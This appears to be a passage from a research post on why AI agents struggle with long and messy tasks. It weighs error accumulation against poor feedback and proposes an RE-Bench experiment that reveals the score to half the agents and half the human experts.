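Long, clean projects are a poor way to choose between the first and third explanations, because a reliable test suite or score both makes the goal clear and exposes errors before they can spread. The tests in the Bun port did both.

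Short, messy tasks are more informative because an agent has little time to build up errors and little to forget. The reweighting issue fits the third explanation, but it is a single case with models from 2024. The low scores on FrontierCode's single-issue tasks are more recent evidence, but some of those tasks involve large changes, so errors could still build up.

RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment hides the score from contestants, so it could be used for a more direct test. Researchers could show the score to half the agents and half the human experts and keep everything else the same. If the agents improved much more than the people, poor feedback during the work would be a major cause of the agents' failures. If the agents improved no more than the people, their training could still be at fault, because an agent that had never learned to choose good experiments might not know what to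 try next even if it could see the score.
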